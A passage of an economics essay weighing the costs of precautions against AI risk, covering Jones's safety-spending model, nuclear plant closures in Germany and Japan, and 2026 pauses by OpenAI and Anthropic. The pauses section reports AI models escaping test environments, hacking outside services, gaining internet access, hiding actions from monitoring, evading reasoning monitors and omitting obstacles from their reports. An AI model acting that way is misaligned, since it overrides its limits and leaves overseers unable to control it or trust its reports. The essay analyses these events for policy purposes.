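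The exact split is uncertain. Foot traffic is a poor measure of manufacturing, and it misses people who shop less often but buy more each time. An order may also frighten people by signalling that the outbreak is severe, as *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out. If an order in Illinois frightened shoppers in Iowa too, a comparison across the border would understate its effect. Goolsbee and Syverson mention one study that attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, though it couldn't rule out that the fall began before the policies did. But other US research also found that legal orders played a small part, according to the review in *Japan's voluntary lockdown*.

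If the same split applied to GDP, the orders would have cost about 0.5% of GDP, and private caution and other disruption from the pandemic would account for the other 3.5%. Private caution was more like wearing a seat belt, because people gave up restaurant meals and theatre tickets largely to protect themselves and could stop being cautious whenever they liked. But the cost was less evenly spread, since theatres lost 99% of their visits while shops selling outdoor power equipment gained slightly.

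In one way, this makes the 4% better evidence for Jones, because it shows what people will give up for safety when nobody forces them. But nobody can avoid an AI catastrophe by staying at home. A government or a group of companies would have to decide on an AI precaution for everyone, and the pandemic's evidence about premiums of that kind comes from the smaller part of the loss. (The small cost of the orders doesn't show that they were useless, as Syverson notes in an article from Chicago Booth, his business school.)

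### Jones's model

Jones doesn't rest his case on the pandemic. He also builds a model in which a typical person divides income $y$ between consumption $c$ and spending $x$ on reducing AI risk. At the end of a period of several years, AI kills everyone with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as spending rises. If people survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth $V$. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

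$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y$$

where $u(c)$ is the benefit from consumption and $\beta$ discounts the future slightly.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would have done if consumed. Writing $s$ for the share of income spent on safety, Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three factors:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}$$

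The first factor, $\eta$, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk, and the third is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. This value is about 180 years if a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year.

For a rough lower bound, Jones takes $\eta$ to be 0.01 and the risk to be 1%:

$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

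From this, Jones concludes that it could be optimal to spend at least 1.8% of GDP. Nobody has measured $\eta$ for AI safety, and he says only that 0.01 seems plausible. If it were 0.001, the figure would be 0.18%.

In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows, and some of the risk remains however much people spend. If they spend $n$ years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

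$$\delta = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,(1-\xi)^n$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and $\xi$ is the share of that removable part that one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline case, $\delta_0$ is 1%, $\varphi$ and $\xi$ are both one half, and the danger comes after ten years. With these values, spending one year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones also lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the danger comes.

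With these numbers, the optimal level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It would be 8.3% if the initial risk were 0.5%, and 29.5% if people also gave some weight to a future generation as large as the present one.

Because all the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran a Monte Carlo simulation, solving the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable fraction from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the number of years before the danger arrives. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs.

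The best level of spending was zero in 33.1% of runs. In these runs, the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it, so even the first dollar is worth more as consumption. Dividing any one of $\delta_0$, $\varphi$ or $\xi$ by five from its baseline value reduces the best level of spending to zero.

### Do the results pass the break-even rule?

Jones's large percentages seem to contain a mistake. In the baseline case, he values removing all the removable risk at 60% of a year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of a year's GDP, more than twice that value, and would remove only two-thirds of that risk.

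The break-even rule leads to the same conclusion. For five of Jones's cases, the table compares the ten-year cost per person, assuming GDP of $85,000 per person, with the value of the risk reduction, assuming $10 million per life.

| Case | Jones's best spending (GDP a year) | Cost per person over ten years | Value of the risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
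| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | $50,000 | $6,700 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $61,000 | $7,400 |

The likely explanation is that Jones counts the safety bought by ten years of spending but weighs it against only one year of lost consumption. If we count all ten years of lost consumption and keep his other baseline numbers, the first dollar spent buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The 1.8% also shrinks to about 0.18% of GDP a year, because it is the share of a single year's income worth spending over all ten years.

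After this correction, the model can still justify spending, but the result depends much more on the size of the risk. With the other baseline numbers unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two medians in the survey Jones cites, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year. The model therefore still supports an enormous budget for someone who accepts the survey, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1%.

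The survey is a weak basis for such a budget. The economist Danial Lashkari, discussing Jones's paper in July 2025 (*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*), warns that answers may depend on how the questions are framed and how easily respondents can call a disaster to mind. He also quotes critics who think the survey's organisers designed it from the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

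Jones still used the original percentages in his August 2025 slides. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, against AI risk. Jones says in the article that he can't give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

He is very probably right about that, even if his percentages are too high. The world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to an estimate in *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next. The estimate relies on grant databases, so it may miss much of what AI companies spend on their own research. But even 0.18% of US GDP is more than $50 billion a year, about 500 times the estimate. A large increase from such a low base could pay for itself if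 the first projects are unusually effective, which Jones's baseline doesn't assume.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a more modest argument for spending. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They don't count the enormous number of future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, although people who worry about extinction often base their case on those people.

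They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They start from published estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. From these, they estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccine prototypes, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cut the probability of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they value that cut as follows:

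1. At least five in nine people die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected deaths prevented.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

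About 80% of the benefits, or $517 billion, go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if benefits to future generations are left out. Shulman and Thornley used cautious numbers at most steps. If the package cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits would be more than five times the cost.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is still a judgement. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. At their valuation, it needs to do so in about one in 1,600 to justify its cost. That is a reasonable margin, though much smaller than the one for a smoke alarm.

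Most of the money is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. By their cautious method, that part breaks even if it cuts the probability of a catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. At the same valuation, spending 1% of GDP, or $310 billion a year, for ten years would need to cut the risk by nearly half a percentage point, which is far harder for an advocate of AI safety research to defend.

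Shulman and Thornley also expect each extra dollar to achieve less than the one before, partly because each precaution leaves less risk for the others to remove. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people and a 10% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but the second one adopted removes only 0.25. The same could happen with AI. If good safety research had already halved the risk, a pause that halved the remaining risk would remove half as much as it would have without the research, at the same cost.

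The argument does not justify measures whose costs to people alive today exceed the benefits to them. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail this test for the United States alone, although a group of countries could sensibly share the cost. Shulman and Thornley reject what they call a strong longtermist policy, which treats the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss and would accept extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. One of their examples is paying researchers large salaries to do other work, in order to slow technologies that pose even very small risks. They warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases, and they think no democratic government could sustain a strong longtermist policy.

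They object to paying a great deal for very little safety, so their argument doesn't rule out slowing AI if that would reduce the risk a lot. They even say that guarding against an AI disaster probably requires cautious deployment as well as research. But they don't estimate what slowing AI would cost or how much it would reduce the risk, and nobody can use their $646 billion figure to defend it.

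### Paying for safety and slowing AI down

Jones's model doesn't estimate the losses from a pause either. He assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to invest in making it safer. In the model, AI can make income grow quickly, and spending on safety doesn't slow that growth. The premium is therefore only the money spent on safety, and excludes the lost growth and delayed cures that a pause could bring. Those losses could be large, since Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept quite large risks from AI if it also cut death rates.

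In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask separately whether society should develop AI that transforms the economy, and what it should pay for safety if it can't stop that development. On the second question, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year even if the risk is only 1%. But that is the price of removing the risk completely, and they don't estimate how much safety the money would buy. Because this finding assumes that development can't be stopped, it can't be used as evidence for stopping it.

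Safety spending is also easier to undo than a pause. If a research programme achieves nothing, a government can cancel it and lose only what it has already spent. Taxpayers would normally pay for the programme, but Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips AI developers use, which would shift more of the cost to the companies creating the risk and their customers.

In practice the two kinds of precaution overlap. Lashkari doubts that we can separate investment in safety from the intensity of AI development, because most of the proposals in one prominent list of safety measures would also affect development. For example, if regulators make a company test a model for three months before releasing it, the precaution means both paying the testers and going three months without the model. Very large safety budgets might slow AI even if nobody intended it. Lashkari puts all US investment in AI at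 about 1% of GDP, the same as Jones's minimum for safety spending, and a safety programme that size would probably hire many of the people who now make AI more capable.

Lashkari also thinks the costs of the Covid response were better defined than those of reducing AI risk, where it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggests another comparison with climate change, whose trends are more predictable and whose disasters are more concrete. He puts current US spending on climate change at roughly 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP.

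He would also like a model in which people learn about the danger as they adopt the technology. The agent in Jones's model chooses a budget once, knowing the odds, whereas a real government could start with a modest budget and revise it as evidence came in. Jones's August 2025 slides end with a list of questions, including whether to "slow down and invest in safety research", but he doesn't estimate what slowing down would cost.

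## Nuclear plant closures: a precaution that gave up benefits

After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, Germany and Japan shut down reactors that had been working normally. Like a pause in AI development, this meant giving up a useful technology to avoid a rare disaster. Because the closures actually happened, economists could estimate their financial cost and the number of deaths they caused.

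### What replaced nuclear power in Germany

Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s, and in 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached much of the country. A government of Social Democrats and Greens later agreed to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government postponed the last closure to the 2030s, but after the Fukushima accident about 250,000 people protested, and by May 2011 the government had restored the 2022 date. Eight of the 17 reactors closed immediately, and the last closed in 2023. Before Fukushima, nuclear plants had produced about a quarter of Germany's electricity.

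While Germany was closing its reactors, it was also building wind and solar farms and the price of coal was falling, so a before-and-after comparison would not show what the closures cost. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from German power plants. The model predicted how much electricity each plant would generate, given demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. They ran it once with the closures and once with the reactors still operating, and took the difference as the effect of the policy.

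Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists estimate the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €35 to €100 per German. Most of that is the value of lives shortened by air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

An earlier working paper, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), gives more detail for the years up to 2017. Nuclear output was 53.2 terawatt-hours a year lower than it would have been without the closures. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of those terawatt-hours, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. To estimate deaths, they calculated how much more each plant emitted and applied published figures for the harm that emissions do in different places. They estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, which they valued at $8.7 billion.

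That death toll may be too high. Damage estimated from pollution monitors near the plants was only $4.3 billion, although this method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. The working paper also put the total cost at $12 billion a year, well above the published range. At its value of $7.9 million per life, the published range corresponds to about 200 to 1,100 deaths a year.

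Other estimates vary even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, attributes 5,800 deaths to the closures, or fewer than 500 a year if spread over the twelve years in which the reactors closed. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) puts the total at 24,000 by March 2026. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, and its figure probably depends heavily on its assumption about coal. In the report's previous edition, WePlanet assumed that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity, whereas in the economists' working paper, hard coal replaced only a little over half.

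Germany burned less fossil fuel as renewables grew, but output from fossil-fuel plants fell by less than it would have if the reactors had stayed open, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*. Defenders of the closures can make a stronger argument, that the closures led Germany to build more renewables. After deciding on the closures, the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35%. Jarvis and colleagues tested this argument by crediting the closures with 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity by 2017. With that credit, the cost of the extra pollution deaths fell only from $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

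### Whether the avoided accidents were worth it

Closing reactors also prevents accidents and leaves less waste to store. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, says in its summary of the working paper that published estimates put these benefits at about $0.2 billion a year. Even a figure far above any in the literature would put them at only $2 billion.

Those estimates depend on the probability of a serious accident, which nobody knows precisely, but the break-even rule shows how high it would have to be to justify the closures. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years. If a German accident would cost $750 billion and the closures cost only €3 billion (about $3.4 billion) a year, the closures break even if they cut the chance of an accident by 0.45 percentage points a year, or prevent one accident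 every 220 years.

The world had two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 25 years with roughly 400 reactors running, or about one for every 5,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany had closed by 2017 would have an accident about once every 500 years. So on the assumptions most favourable to the closures, they cost a little over twice what they were worth. If the closures cost €8 billion a year and an accident would cost $330 billion, the ratio is about fourteen to one.

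A margin of two is not large, given that the accident rate is based on only two accidents. The closures would have been worthwhile if German reactors were more than twice as dangerous as the average, or if an accident in a crowded part of Germany would have cost more than $1.7 trillion. As with a house fire, people who dislike risk may reasonably pay more than the expected saving to prevent a rare but very large loss. On the other hand, the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that Germany wasn't using, so the worldwide rate may be too high for German reactors. Some of the replacement electricity also came from France and the Czech Republic, which also have reactors.

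Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. They are probably right, but their conclusion depends on a judgement about accident probabilities as well as a finding about coal.

### How higher electricity prices led to deaths in Japan

Japan's shutdown was faster and more complete. All its reactors had stopped by May 2012, and only two ran again before August 2015. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity, and power companies replaced it mostly with imported fossil fuels. The extra cost averaged 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of GDP.

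Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, looked for deaths caused by the resulting rise in electricity prices. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating, so people who cut back in winter may be colder. The researchers studied monthly records from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014, in three steps:

1. They estimated how households responded to prices. Each region had a single power company, which needed the government's permission to raise its prices, and those that had relied more on nuclear power generally raised them more. When prices rose by 10%, households used about 3% less electricity, with a delay of about two months because they learned the new price from their bills.
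2. They estimated how cold weather affected deaths. Each extra hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.03%, compared with an hour at 15–19°C.
3. They checked whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive. A 10% price rise increased the effect of each freezing hour by about 0.01 percentage points. The increase showed up in deaths from cardiovascular disease, which cold is known to worsen, but not in deaths from respiratory disease.

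In the second and third steps, the researchers adjusted for each city's usual seasonal pattern, for changes in each city from year to year, and for anything that affected all the cities in the same month. They attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities over the four years to higher prices. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths.

For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from Fukushima's radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, for a total of 1,362. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, said in its abstract that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The published version makes this claim in the text but not in the abstract. The claim depends on the scaling up, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities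 are slightly fewer than the accident's 1,362.

Scaling up from these cities assumes that the rest of Japan has the same weather and responds to prices in the same way. Sapporo, in the far north, has about 2,000 freezing hours a year, while the cities around Tokyo have about 40. Northern households also use more kerosene and gas for heating, although the results still hold without the northern cities.

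The shutdown may also have caused only part of the price rise. Prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, but also by 14% in Okinawa, which had never had nuclear power, at a time when world oil prices were high. If prices would have risen by 14% everywhere without the shutdown, it caused only a half to two-thirds of the increase in the regions that had depended most on nuclear power. The national death toll from the shutdown would then be between 2,000 and 3,000, still higher than the accident's.

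However, the study leaves out deaths caused by pollution from the extra fossil fuels, and those deaths make up most of the German estimate.

### The wrong accident to compare with

The shutdown couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened, so the two death tolls alone don't show whether it was a good precaution. The 4,500 deaths should be compared with the deaths the shutdown prevented by making another accident less likely. If another accident would also have killed 1,362 people, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to make up for the 4,500 deaths.

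Comparing the financial costs leads to a similar conclusion. The replacement fuel cost 12.4 trillion yen over the four years, and the estimated cost of Fukushima is 35 to 80 trillion yen. Leaving deaths aside, the shutdown breaks even only if it prevented at least a 15% chance of a second Fukushima. At the worldwide accident rate, about 50 reactors would have a 4% chance of an accident in four years.

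Japan had good reason to think its accident rate was higher just after the accident, since other coastal plants might have had the same weaknesses. A shutdown of several months would have cost much less than one of four years, and inspections during that time could have found the worst problems. Neidell and colleagues don't estimate what inspectors learned or how much safer the reactors became, and they acknowledge that a future meltdown could be far deadlier than Fukushima.

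The evacuation was a precaution too, and it accounts for nine-tenths of the deaths they attribute to the accident. It presumably prevented some radiation deaths, but they don't say how many.

### Why so few people noticed the cost

In both countries, closing nuclear plants led to some deaths, but nobody can say whose. Someone who died of heart disease in a cold flat in Sapporo might have died that winter anyway, and no doctor could have traced the death to a decision about reactors. The increases in deaths are so small that they are visible only in statistics. The economists' highest estimate for Germany is about 13 deaths a year per million people, and the estimate for Japan is about nine.

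The fuel costs appeared in company accounts and household bills, but the deaths weren't in any budget. The governments didn't have to weigh those deaths against the risk of an accident before closing the reactors. The main estimates of the deaths came out more than eight years after Fukushima.

By contrast, people could easily picture a meltdown. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the closures. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that this is partly because deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to a particular power plant. He also notes that the benefits of closing reactors are hard to measure, so people may have had little information about either the harms or the benefits. The closures did much more harm than the seat-belt interlock that Americans fought in 1974, but the interlock annoyed drivers every day, while hardly anyone could see the harm from the closures.

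The German closures reduced the operating profits of nuclear plants by about $1.6 billion a year, according to Jarvis and colleagues, but raised profits at coal plants by about $0.7 billion. The four big companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, so they had less reason to fight the closures than their nuclear losses suggest. Consumers paid most of the costs. Neidell and colleagues think that poorer households in Japan may have suffered most, since they are the most likely to turn the heating down when prices rise.

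Japan could restart its reactors, but that would not bring back the people who had died because of the closures.

### How an AI pause would differ

A pause in AI development could also cause deaths that are easy to overlook, for example if people died waiting for treatments that AI would have helped to find. But even the worst reactor accident would do limited harm, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. At 1,100 deaths a year, the German closures would have caused 11,000 deaths in a decade. A precaution that caused that many deaths but removed a 1-in-700,000 chance of everyone dying would, on average, save more lives than it took. The closures are therefore poor evidence that a pause would do more harm than good.

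It would also be much harder to tell whether a pause had removed even that small a risk. Estimates of nuclear risk are rough, even though Germany had run reactors since the 1960s and the world had seen serious accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011. Nobody has operated a superintelligence, so there is no accident rate to start from.

The reactors were also already built and supplying electricity. Neidell and colleagues point out that existing plants are cheap to run while new ones are expensive to build, so the case for keeping old reactors open is stronger than the case for building more. A pause on more capable AI would leave today's systems running, which makes it more like a decision not to build new reactors. Economists had hourly records of what Germany's power plants produced, so they could estimate what the country lost by closing reactors. To estimate the losses from a pause, they would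 have to predict what unbuilt AI systems would have achieved.

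## Slowing leading AI developers by weeks or months

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their AI development to improve safety. Unlike the nuclear closures, these pauses were partial and lasted only weeks. They provide some direct evidence of what a short AI pause involves, although neither company has published what its pause cost. Several groups have since proposed rules for slowing AI development by months.

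### What the companies stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

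The next pause was wider but shorter. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its most advanced models and stopped running them internally. It resumed both 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

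OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17.

Over the summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions by each company.

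On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's next delay, which no incident had prompted. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's alignment with human values and intentions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei admits they will make up for part of the delay.

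At the start of December, OpenAI was training and releasing models again, while Anthropic was still holding back one training run. Neither company had announced a general stop. But employees of both were discussing whether to keep future models inside the company or stop training more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people can reliably control them.

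Outsiders can't easily check any of these pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because the company disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

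### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Neither statement is a good measure of the time or money lost, because a company that wants credit for being careful has a reason to stress its sacrifices, and a prospectus normally lists anything that might go wrong.

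Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

OpenAI's customers waited two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less to use than GPT-6 Astra did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says the new model also scores 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But without the pauses, GPT-6.2 Astra might have arrived earlier too.

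Rising sales wouldn't show that the pauses were cheap, because customers pay for models that a company has already trained. The loss comes later, if the next model is late. Nor can the companies' rankings settle the matter. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of legal tasks, but OpenAI chose the test, and both companies had paused some of their work. (Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day.)

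A week's delay also gives up more progress as AI development speeds up. The nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the same is true of the work Anthropic has delayed, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year ago.

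Still, pauses this short don't need to remove much risk to be worthwhile. If they cost $10 billion in total, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be $30 per American. They would break even by cutting each American's risk of death by 0.0003 percentage points, or about 1 in 330,000.

### What the pauses achieved

OpenAI has some evidence that its September pause made its systems more secure. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and used these and other weaknesses to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

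OpenAI may not have found all the weaknesses. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several more from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

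Alignment shows less sign of progress. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because alignment gets harder as models become more capable.

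These tests don't show that the pauses failed, since OpenAI used the pauses mainly to improve security and the scores might have been worse without them. But a company that can patch software in two weeks may need much longer to learn how to align a more capable model, which is a reason to consider longer slowdowns.

### Proposals for pacing

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. They didn't say when anyone should use those tools to slow down.

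Critics accused them of virtue signalling, naivety about China and seeking rules that would protect their own companies, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The answer is that a company that stops alone loses the benefits of continuing while its rivals go on creating most of the risk, as in Conitzer's story about the tenants and their candles.

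Amodei signed the letter and set out his own position in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He hopes that slowing the growth of capabilities could gain a year or two for work on alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He asked companies to let independent evaluators work inside them and to coordinate on the pace of progress, and called for global cooperation.

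In his November essay, he argued that only a law could make every company comply. His proposed law would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. It would also make each company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days but exempts safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research.

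Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes good practice can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. A few hours after the November essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published a different proposal, for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

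The most detailed menu of options is in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group, which forecasts AI progress, suggests four kinds of rule:

- **A pause.** Companies stop improving their most advanced models, for instance by using all their computing power to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap.
- **Compute floors.** Companies must use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. They must publish the safety research, so that a company that used it to improve capabilities would be paying to help its competitors.
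- **A model lag.** Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk cap.** Independent assessors estimate the existential risk each company creates, and the government limits it to, say, 1% a month.

In principle, the group prefers the risk cap because it would let companies keep advancing when they can show that doing so is safe. But the cap depends on assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

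A limit of 1% a month is also very loose. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months.

In the group's worked example, the most dangerous period begins with an AI that can fully automate coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. If development went at full speed, this period would last 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With good risk assessments, the chance would fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China, which the group counts as a success.

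If a takeover is as bad as death, cutting its probability by 35 percentage points is worth $3.5 million a person, which is far outside the range where that exchange rate makes sense. Even if the group has overestimated the cut a hundredfold, it is still worth $35,000 a person. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the numbers are roughly right. The group says it is highly uncertain about them and offers them only as an example.

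The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a rule that takes effect only if the danger appears. The government would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

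People who doubt that automated research will be dangerous can accept this more easily, since they expect it to cost very little. In the meantime, the institute recommends 23 preparatory measures. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. That is about 25 cents per American, so a year's funding would break even by cutting each American's risk of death by 1 in 40 million.

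A government that waits for a threshold may react too late. The institute itself asks how long policymakers would have if progress stays exponential. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agreed a milestone had passed, more dangerous ones might have passed too. Its members want aggressive pacing from about the point when AI fully automates coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start now, but all favour a moderate trial.

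### Combining a limit on risk with a deadline

The proposals are meant to keep the risk low without letting a rival catch up. Whether both are possible depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how productive that research would have to be.

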